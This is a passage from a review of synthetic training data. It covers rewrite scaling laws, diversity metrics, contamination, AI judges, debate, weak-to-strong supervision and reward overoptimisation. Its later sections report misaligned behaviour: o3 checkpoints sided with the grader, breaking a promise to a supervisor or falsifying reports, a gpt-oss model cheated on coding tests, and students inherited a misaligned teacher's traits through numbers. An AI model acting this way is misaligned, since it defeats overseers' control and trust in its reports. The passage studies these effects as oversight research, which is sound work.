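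That ceiling falls because the larger models also have more real text. If the corpus stays the same size while the model grows, the same constants make the ceiling rise slightly, which agrees with Kim, Kotha and colleagues. But Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis trained no model larger than 600 million parameters, so their conclusion about 7 billion parameters was a forecast.

### Paying for the rewriting

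Most of these studies treat generation as free. In October 2026, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included its cost. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token. A generator with M parameters uses about 2M operations per token to read the original and another 2M to write the new version. If a share R of the training tokens is synthetic, generation takes this fraction of the total:

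4MR / (6N + 4MR)

With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and R = 0.32, that is 27 per cent for a student with 1 billion parameters but less than 2 per cent for one with 22 billion. Rewriting therefore takes relatively less compute as the student grows, which is one reason the best synthetic share rises with the compute budget. The best share for loss on Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text, rose from under 10 per cent in the smallest runs to 32 per cent at 10²² operations.

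The researchers had predicted that 32 per cent rewrites would work best, based on smaller runs that used at most a thirty-third of the computation. They then trained four models with 22 billion parameters on different proportions of FineWeb pages and FinePhrase rewrites. The model with 32 per cent rewrites did best. Its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, within 1.1 per cent of the forecast, compared with 1.061 for the model trained on real text alone.

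This shows that rewrites can help a model well above 7 billion parameters, but it does not directly refute the earlier forecast. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis tested their models on more text from the training corpus, and their formula assumes that a paraphrased token is never worth more than a new real one. Roberts and colleagues had plenty of new real text but still got better results by replacing some of it with rewrites, because Paloma includes material that is rare in FineWeb's educational pages. A third of the average improvement came from program code, which the generator had been trained on and the real pages mostly lacked. On C4, a collection of ordinary English web pages, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.828 and 0.827.

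The same mechanism explains why the best share of synthetic text differs so much by subject. For mathematics and code, it reached 100 per cent within the budgets tested. That result reflects FineWeb and the one generator used more than it reflects mathematics. Rewrites helped less when the source was DCLM, a stronger web corpus than FineWeb.

Roberts and colleagues also removed most of the outside knowledge a generator could add. They trained a generator on one pass through 5 billion real tokens, then had it rewrite the same text to train a student model of the same size. The generator learned the task from only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. Students with 550 million to 3 billion parameters all reached a lower loss with these rewrites than with any number of passes over the real text alone. For the largest student, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 per cent at the smallest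 budget to 71 per cent at the largest.

Generating synthetic text takes only part of the compute, since the student model also has to train on it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the compute used by a method that also trains its 1-billion-parameter generator by reinforcement learning. Preparing and running the generator took 26.7 per cent of the total for a 400-million-parameter student and 19.2 per cent for one with 1.1 billion. The whole process used 5.0 times as much compute as repeating the real text for the smaller student and 2.6 times as much for the larger, mostly because pretraining took longer.

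### Falling prices and restricted outputs

Capable generators are becoming much cheaper to use. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This figure does not measure the cost of rewriting a trillion tokens. A developer who already uses a 1-billion-parameter generator can't save much by moving to a smaller one, so further savings depend on faster software and cheaper computing. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), puts the pace of cost decline for AI at six times that for computing.

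Falling prices matter more when the generator needs to be strong, such as for planning a document or solving a hard problem. A project like EntiGraph, which used GPT-4 to generate 455 million tokens, would cost far less today. But the usual ban on using a commercial model's outputs to train competing models is also an obstacle in these cases. A company building a general-purpose assistant is probably competing with OpenAI, but a hospital that trains a model on paraphrases of its own guidelines probably isn't.

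Such a company can use an open model instead, though open licences sometimes carry conditions too. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on its output, but any such model they distribute must have a name beginning with "Llama". These limits matter little for routine rewriting, which small open models do about as well as large ones, but they matter more for difficult reasoning, where the best generators are usually commercial. The largest companies are least affected, because they can generate text with their own unreleased models. Roberts and colleagues' results with generators they made themselves suggest that smaller developers could also use their own models for rewriting, if those results hold above 3 billion parameters.

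### Beyond the tested range

The largest published test of a scaling law for rewrites is still small. At 10²² operations, a 22-billion-parameter model can train on only about 75 billion tokens, while the training mix for Arcee's Trinity had 20 trillion. Kang and colleagues say that their trends need checking above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and nobody has published a controlled comparison at that size. Arcee's use of trillions of synthetic tokens shows that it thought they were worth paying for, but there is no matching version of Trinity trained without them to compare it with.

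It is also unclear whether a lower pretraining loss still matters after months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may teach some of the same skills. Roberts and colleagues tried only four rewriting formats, all from FinePhrase, so the best share could be quite different for other kinds of text. Most of these studies used generators stronger than their students. A company training the most capable model has no stronger generator, and the only evidence here for that situation comes from students with at most 3 billion parameters.

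## Quality and diversity of generated data, from 2023

A scaling law treats all tokens of one kind as equivalent, but two generated datasets of the same size can have very different effects on a student model. Part of the difference is what people loosely call quality, which combines several properties. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates validity, fidelity, diversity and utility. An example is valid if its facts and answer are correct, and has high fidelity if it resembles real text. Diversity is a property of the whole dataset. An example's utility is how much it improves a given student model, which depends on how difficult it is for that model and on what else is in the dataset.

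A dataset of correct examples can still teach a model little if the examples are too similar. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) took 7 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one 999 times. In an example from their prompt, a problem about selling clips in April and May becomes one about selling gum in September and October. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions, so most are probably right. But the resulting 7,000 problems involve only about seven lines of reasoning, and student models did better when the same number of problems came from more original problems.

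In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) measured how easy each training example was by averaging the probability that a small classifier gave to its correct label during training. In sentiment and emotion classification, generated examples were mostly easier than human ones. Their difficulty was also less consistent across classifiers, and an example that was easy for one was often hard for another. On a five-way sentiment test, classifiers trained on generated data scored 38 to 43 per cent, while one trained on the same amount of human data scored 58. The researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text to match the size of the human datasets after removing near-duplicates.

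### Why tuned models repeat themselves

A model trained on human preferences tends to give the same few answers to an open question. Researchers call this mode collapse. It happens within one model, unlike model collapse, the loss of rare cases over several generations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it partly to the people who compare answers, who tend to prefer familiar text. Suppose the reward for answer y is

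r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where u is the answer's real merit, p is its probability under the pretrained model, and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. Reinforcement learning maximises this reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The best the trained model can then do is give each answer a probability proportional to

p(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

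If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1 and common answers become more common. For example, if the pretrained model gives three equally good metaphors probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, γ = 2 changes these to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. With γ = 5, the first gets 97 per cent and the third almost never appears.

To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, which gave an α of about 0.6. Some of this preference may reflect real merit, since typical text is often clearer. Not every kind of tuning narrows a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that output can also be more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct both too little and too much variety.

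### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. The researchers could not establish the cause, but they suggest shared data or training on other models' output.

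The effect is probably smaller than these figures imply. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a style even when their ideas differ, so comparing them with answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is about 0.11, makes 0.8 look more extreme than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs from Jiang and colleagues' data that answered the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

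The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of 750 answers compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from crowdworkers but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of them. The baseline matters less to a developer, because about 8,000 of every 10,000 such metaphors generated with a plain prompt will compare time to a river, whatever people would have written.

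### Measuring diversity

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, give a measure of how many distinct items a set effectively contains. The user picks a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities of all pairs among n items form an n-by-n table K. The table K/n has n eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. They describe how the set's content divides among independent directions. The score is

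VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

with 0 log 0 counted as 0. For four copies of one item, every entry of K is 1, and all the weight falls on a single eigenvalue. For four unrelated items, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the weight divides equally. The middle two rows below apply the formula to sets in between:

| Four items | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
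| Every pair 0.8 similar | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Every pair 0.7 similar | 0.775, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 | 2.2 |
| Unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.7, so the score would count four different metaphors for time as about two distinct answers. Its accuracy therefore depends on the similarity function. Nonsense can also score highly, since four strings of random words are unrelated too, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that give more weight to rare items or to duplicates.

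Wang and colleagues instead compare a generated set with a reference set, which lets them score fidelity and diversity separately. Fidelity depends on a, the average distance from each generated item to the nearest reference item. Diversity depends on how much that distance grows, to W, if the generated items have to be spread over the whole reference set. With κ as the average distance between two randomly drawn reference items, the scores are

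fidelity = exp(−a/κ), diversity = exp(−(W − a)/κ)

Suppose the reference has one problem about prices and one about speeds, a distance d apart, and the generated set contains only copies of the price problem. Then a is 0 and fidelity is perfect. Matching the reference requires moving half the copies a distance d to the speed problem, so W is d/2. κ is also d/2, because two random draws from the reference differ half the time, so diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37.

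They scored seven versions of GSM8K this way, all of similar size but generated from between 7 and about 750 seed problems, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each. Diversity had a correlation of 0.973 with the model's accuracy on the GSM8K test. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.670, which could be chance with only seven sets. The experiment could hardly have detected an effect of fidelity, because the researchers varied the number of seeds and deliberately kept fidelity about the same.

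### Ways of adding variety

Using more seeds is thus the remedy with the clearest measured benefit to a student model, at least in grade-school mathematics. A model fine-tuned on one rewrite of every GSM8K training problem outperformed one fine-tuned on the human-written originals, though GPT-5.2's solutions may have contributed to that result. The evidence for most other remedies concerns the generated text rather than what a student learned from it.

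Persona prompting adds a description of a person to each request, so a nurse might lead to a problem about doses and a lorry driver to one about fuel. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, compiled Persona Hub, a collection of a billion descriptions drawn from web data. According to the news site The Decoder, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.07 million problems made with these personas scored 64.9 per cent on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. That is a strong result for a small model of the time, but the score alone does not show how much was due to the personas and how much to the million extra problems. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, found that prompts generated with personas still had a significantly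 less varied vocabulary than prompts written by humans.

A persona can also be a request for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and measured effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score:

| Answers measured | Plain prompt | Poet persona |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| 750 from 15 models | 43.7 | 120.2 |

Much of this gain may be in wording rather than ideas. When a language model sorted the answers by their central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. But the most common idea's share of the answers that the model could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent.

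In the table, pooling 15 models more than doubled the effective rank, but the pool had 15 times as many answers, which alone raises the figure. Jiang and colleagues warn that a mixture may add little if its models were trained similarly. Choosing one suitable generator may matter as much as combining several. In the FinePhrase study of rewritten web pages, the best generator was a small model whose output was less repetitive than its rival's. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) trains a router to pick a model for each request.

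Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy is verbalized sampling, in which a model is prompted for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. Models asked directly for a US state keep naming California and Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution, it gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a collection of pretraining text. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report better results from student models trained on mathematics data made this way.

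Asking for probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling helpful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compares the method with a plain request to list all the answers, on questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of them with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Listing facts is a different task from writing stories, but the simpler prompt is worth trying first.

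With a topic taxonomy, the developer draws up a tree of subjects and generates examples for every branch, which guarantees coverage only of the subjects on the tree. Jiang and colleagues built 17 categories by hand from about 100 examples, but when they sorted 26,070 real open-ended requests into them, GPT-4o found 314 more categories. Lago and colleagues tested categories of difficulty by showing generators examples labelled easy, hard and ambiguous, and the difficulty of the output did not change consistently. The tool-use tasks built from a list of 100 behaviours worked better, but they also targeted the model's weak points, so the list alone may not explain the gain.

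Developers can also change the preference training that narrows the range of the generator's outputs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting training pairs, and other methods that reward novelty directly. Unlike changing a prompt, these methods require access to the model's weights.

### Selecting whole groups

Most filters score each example separately, so they can keep a thousand good examples that all teach the same thing. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, October 2026) tested scoring whole groups instead. Jiao and Xiong trained a model with and without a group of examples and measured the change in its loss on a small reference set. For comparison, they scored each example in the same way and averaged the scores over the group.

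They then built groups of rephrased web pages with nearly the same average score but different mixtures of topics. The group scores varied widely, which the averages had hidden. Next they trained a 400-million-parameter model further on groups chosen by each method. The table gives the average over eight tests, and the score on SQuAD, a reading test in which the model writes its answer:

| How they chose the groups | Average, groups of 5,120 | SQuAD | Average, groups of 10,240 | SQuAD |
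|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.7 | 7.5 | 29.7 | 7.5 |
| At random | 30.9 | 9.7 | 30.8 | 10.5 |
| By individual scores | 31.2 | 10.3 | 30.5 | 9.7 |
| By group scores | 32.0 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 9.7 |

Jiao and Xiong emphasise the three tests with written answers, where the smaller groups chosen by group score improved on the starting model by a relative 16.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for individual scores and 4.7 per cent for random choice. Most of that gain came from SQuAD, where the advantage disappeared with the larger groups. Group scoring still had the best average at both sizes and in a separate reinforcement learning experiment, so the principle looks sound, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

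Scoring a group requires a training run, which takes a lot of compute. Individual scores are most misleading when the examples in a group push the model's parameters in different directions, and a developer can measure that disagreement with little compute. Jiao and Xiong fully scored only the fifth of groups with the most disagreement and found 75 per cent of the groups that belonged in the top tenth. A fifth picked at random contained 20 per cent of them. Overlap between examples is also a problem when a model sets its own tasks, because each new task may look useful while the collection as a whole becomes less varied.

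### Rephrased test questions

An example can be correct, realistic and unlike the rest of its set but still spoil an evaluation by restating a test question. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore list benchmark contamination separately, under trustworthiness. The usual filter checks for shared words or phrases, so it can miss a paraphrase. If a benchmark contains the problem about the bakery that packs 12 rolls to a bag, fills 15 bags and has 7 rolls left over, a generator might write, "Each sack from a baker holds a dozen buns. After filling 15 sacks, 7 buns remain. What was the day's total?" The answer is still 187, but the two versions share only 3 of their 36 different words. That is an overlap of 0.08, and Lago and colleagues' fairly strict filter for near-duplicates removes examples at 0.4.

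In 2023 Shuo Yang and others, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how much training on rephrased test questions can inflate benchmark scores. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way matched GPT-4 on the benchmarks concerned. They also found rephrased test problems, apparently included by accident, in synthetic datasets that other developers had made with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model trained on a benchmark's questions can reproduce them in the data it generates, even when no one asks for them.

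Their safeguard first uses embeddings to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, then has a strong language model judge whether any of them is a rephrasing. This catches changes of wording, but someone has to decide how similar a problem must be to count as a rephrasing. The gum problem has different numbers and a different answer from the clips problem, yet a student trained on 999 versions of a test question has an advantage over one that has seen none. Developers can also remove known test questions from the seed data before generating new examples. Neither method works for a benchmark the developer does not have, so the safest evidence comes from tests written after the training data was complete, such as problems from a later year's competition.

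## AI judges in place of human oversight, from 2024

Legal summaries, research plans and replies to upset customers can't be filtered by looking for something definite, as copied test questions can, so an LLM judge decides which versions a student model trains on, guided by principles, as in Constitutional AI, or by a rubric. The student then trains on any unsound answers the judge accepts. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, 300 of them unsound, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. The unsound share falls from 30 to 16 per cent, but the 120 unsound answers that remain probably have features in common, because they all convinced the same judge, and the student can learn those features.

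People can correct an AI judge only if they can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as models improve. Most research on scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people cannot easily check, relies on the idea that criticizing work can be easier than producing it. For example, finding a factor of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 is easy. However, although people can often quickly confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out, confirming that a long program has no flaws can be harder than writing it.

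### Critic models

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside a certain folder. The function checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name, and CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

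To get reliable training data, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where at least one serious bug was, they could tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded expert. OpenAI trained the critic on these rankings by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

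Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on inserted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made itself. The second figure is the better guide to ordinary use because most of CriticGPT's training data had inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

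CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Its longer critiques caught more real problems but also included more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports.

### Debate

A critic may be wrong, so another option is to let a second model answer it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Suppose the question is whether a 90-page lease allows subletting. If one debater quotes a clause that permits it and the other quotes a later clause that requires the landlord's written consent, the judge has to compare two clauses instead of reading 90 pages.

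Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the best known of these experiments, Akbir Khan and others had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent for model judges and from 60 to 88 per cent for human judges.

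Those judges lacked the text, so any accurate quotation helped them. Results have been mixed when the judge can see everything the debaters see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate in this setting on code and logic problems, with five pairings of models. Debate beat consultancy in the three most capable pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and debate made no difference. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. For problems of this kind, a developer may need little more than a critic and a judge that checks the critic's claims.

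The form of the argument may matter more for weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for two stronger judges. The other pair of models tested showed no significant difference between judges.

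*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but a p-value of 1.0 is no evidence of that. According to the title, weaker AI models do not correct their judgments this way, which is a problem for synthetic data because a pipeline that labels a million examples needs a model as the judge.

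### Weak supervisors and strong students

Weak-to-strong training skips the argument and simply trains a strong model on a weaker one's labels. In 2023 Collin Burns and others at OpenAI used this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a stronger model on those labels. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

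(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the strong model trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, once the training also reinforced its own confident answers over the labels. In predicting which chat answers people prefer, plain training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This result is discouraging for AI judges, whose job is to predict such preferences.

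A strong student model can outperform its weaker supervisor because pretraining has already taught it most of the task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this explanation. The student can ignore random labelling mistakes more easily than systematic ones. If the supervisor always marks sarcastic reviews as positive, for example, the student can learn that rule too. The follow-up studies that the paper cites include attempts to combine weak supervision with debate.

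### What judges like

LLM judges make consistent errors. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and others found that GPT-4's verdicts on chat answers agreed with people's over 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found several biases. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25 points higher, though the data were limited and the models also favoured some competitors. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng strengthened the case that models favour their own work by fine-tuning models to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them.

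People have a similar weakness. McAleese and colleagues' contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

Length is easier to test because researchers can change it without changing the content. Zheng and others took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. Stronger judges still have a milder form of the bias. When Yann Dubois and others told one GPT-4 model to be brief or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

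AI judges also favor answers that sound confident. When Dongryeol Lee and others added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their substance, judges including GPT-4o marked the answers down. A model trained on such judgments would learn to stop expressing uncertainty, even where it is justified.

### Optimising against a fixed judge

A small bias in a judge does little damage when a developer uses the judge to choose between two answers, but it does more when training searches for whatever the judge scores highest. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large reward model's scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on synthetic comparisons labelled by the large model, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the large model's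 score.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. When a developer samples n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the true score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how well the judge tracks the truth at first and β how quickly its errors take over. The score peaks at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

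| Answers sampled per prompt | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The small judge's score keeps rising all the way down the table, so a developer who watches only that score cannot see the peak in the true score. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. The "true" score also came from a model, so the exact curves may not carry over to human judgment, but one would expect a rise and fall whenever a judge is good on average and wrong in particular places. The same applies to other imperfect signals, including weak software tests and agreement among a model's own answers.

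### Traits that filters cannot find

Bad examples can get past a judge, but a model can also pick up a trait from examples that all look harmless, as Alex Cloud and others described in 2025. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A program removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, and they trained a student model on the rest. When the animal was an owl, a small GPT-4.1 student named it as its favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. They called this subliminal learning. In a cat example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student trained only on numbers answers "Purrfect!" when asked for its favourite animal.

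Harmful traits can spread the same way. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, students trained on numbers it generated gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short argument explains why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. Training the student to shrink this difference moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's is

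Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input was about. With a different base model, J is different and the argument fails.

It holds only for small steps and does not establish how strong the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters have less reason to worry about the effect. However, the paper studies open models, while the most reliable examples involve GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

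A content filter offers little protection here, because no single example contains the trait for even a stricter judge or a human reader to find. Knowing where the data came from is more useful. A developer can use a generator with a different base model, or test the generator for unwanted traits before using its output. Fine-tuning a model on text from an earlier version of itself is the riskiest arrangement, and it is common. This makes it more important for developers to disclose which models generated their data, which critics said Anthropic's training summary failed to do.

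### Siding with the grader

A student model can also learn about the grader itself. It might do good work because its developers want that or because it expects the grader to reward it, and these two motives look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to distinguish the motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

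They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts, about 20 million tokens for each copy. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so there was no behaviour to imitate. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

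logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

with logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Using two opposed preferences matters, because a model told only that the grader likes a style might reasonably assume that users like it too.

The researchers tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

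They then tried a choice with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
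| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

A second test, on falsifying reports, gave similar results. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained until it cheated on coding tasks. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 to 15 points.

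The method has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on three of four tests it failed to identify the model trained to please users, perhaps because that training had not worked. The tasks were mostly short, and the o3 trend comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result might only mean that the documents were poorly made. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

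*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, explains why training might favour the habit of reasoning about reward. It divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward, a share p with average score s, and the rest, with average score l. The expected score is ps + (1 − p)l, and training raises the log-odds of p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), so the habit spreads if it scores better than the alternative. If a developer runs 1,000 updates in one environment, a skill specific to that environment gets all 1,000. If the updates are spread evenly across 100 environments, each specific skill gets 10, while a habit that works in all of them still gets 1,000.

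Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this reasoning into a formal framework for why traits become more common in training. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines, but its application to frontier models remains a forecast. The increase measured in the o3 run cannot confirm that variety was the cause, because the experiment compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. Variety should also benefit general skills such as arithmetic, so the prediction is not an argument for training on fewer environments. However, the thousands of generated environments now in use could encourage strategies such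 as reward-seeking, and benchmark scores would not reveal this.

### Spot checks, mixed judges and verifiers

Human spot checks can show roughly how often an AI judge is wrong. If people examine 300 accepted examples and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 10,000 examples in a million. They should also examine rejected examples, because a judge that penalises justified uncertainty will reject good answers. Spot checks do not correct biases that people share with the judge, such as a preference for longer answers.

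Combining several AI judges helps when they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently, their majority verdict is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. Using judges from different developers should therefore reduce favouritism towards one generator's style, but it will do less to reduce a bias towards long or confident answers if all the judges share it.

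A verifier that cannot score a whole answer can still check parts of it for the judge, such as whether a quotation appears in the source, a sum is right or a program runs. This leaves fewer ways to fool the judge. It does not prevent reward-seeking, which the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had learned from automatic software tests. It also does not detect subliminal traits, because a list of numbers that carries them can pass any check of its format.

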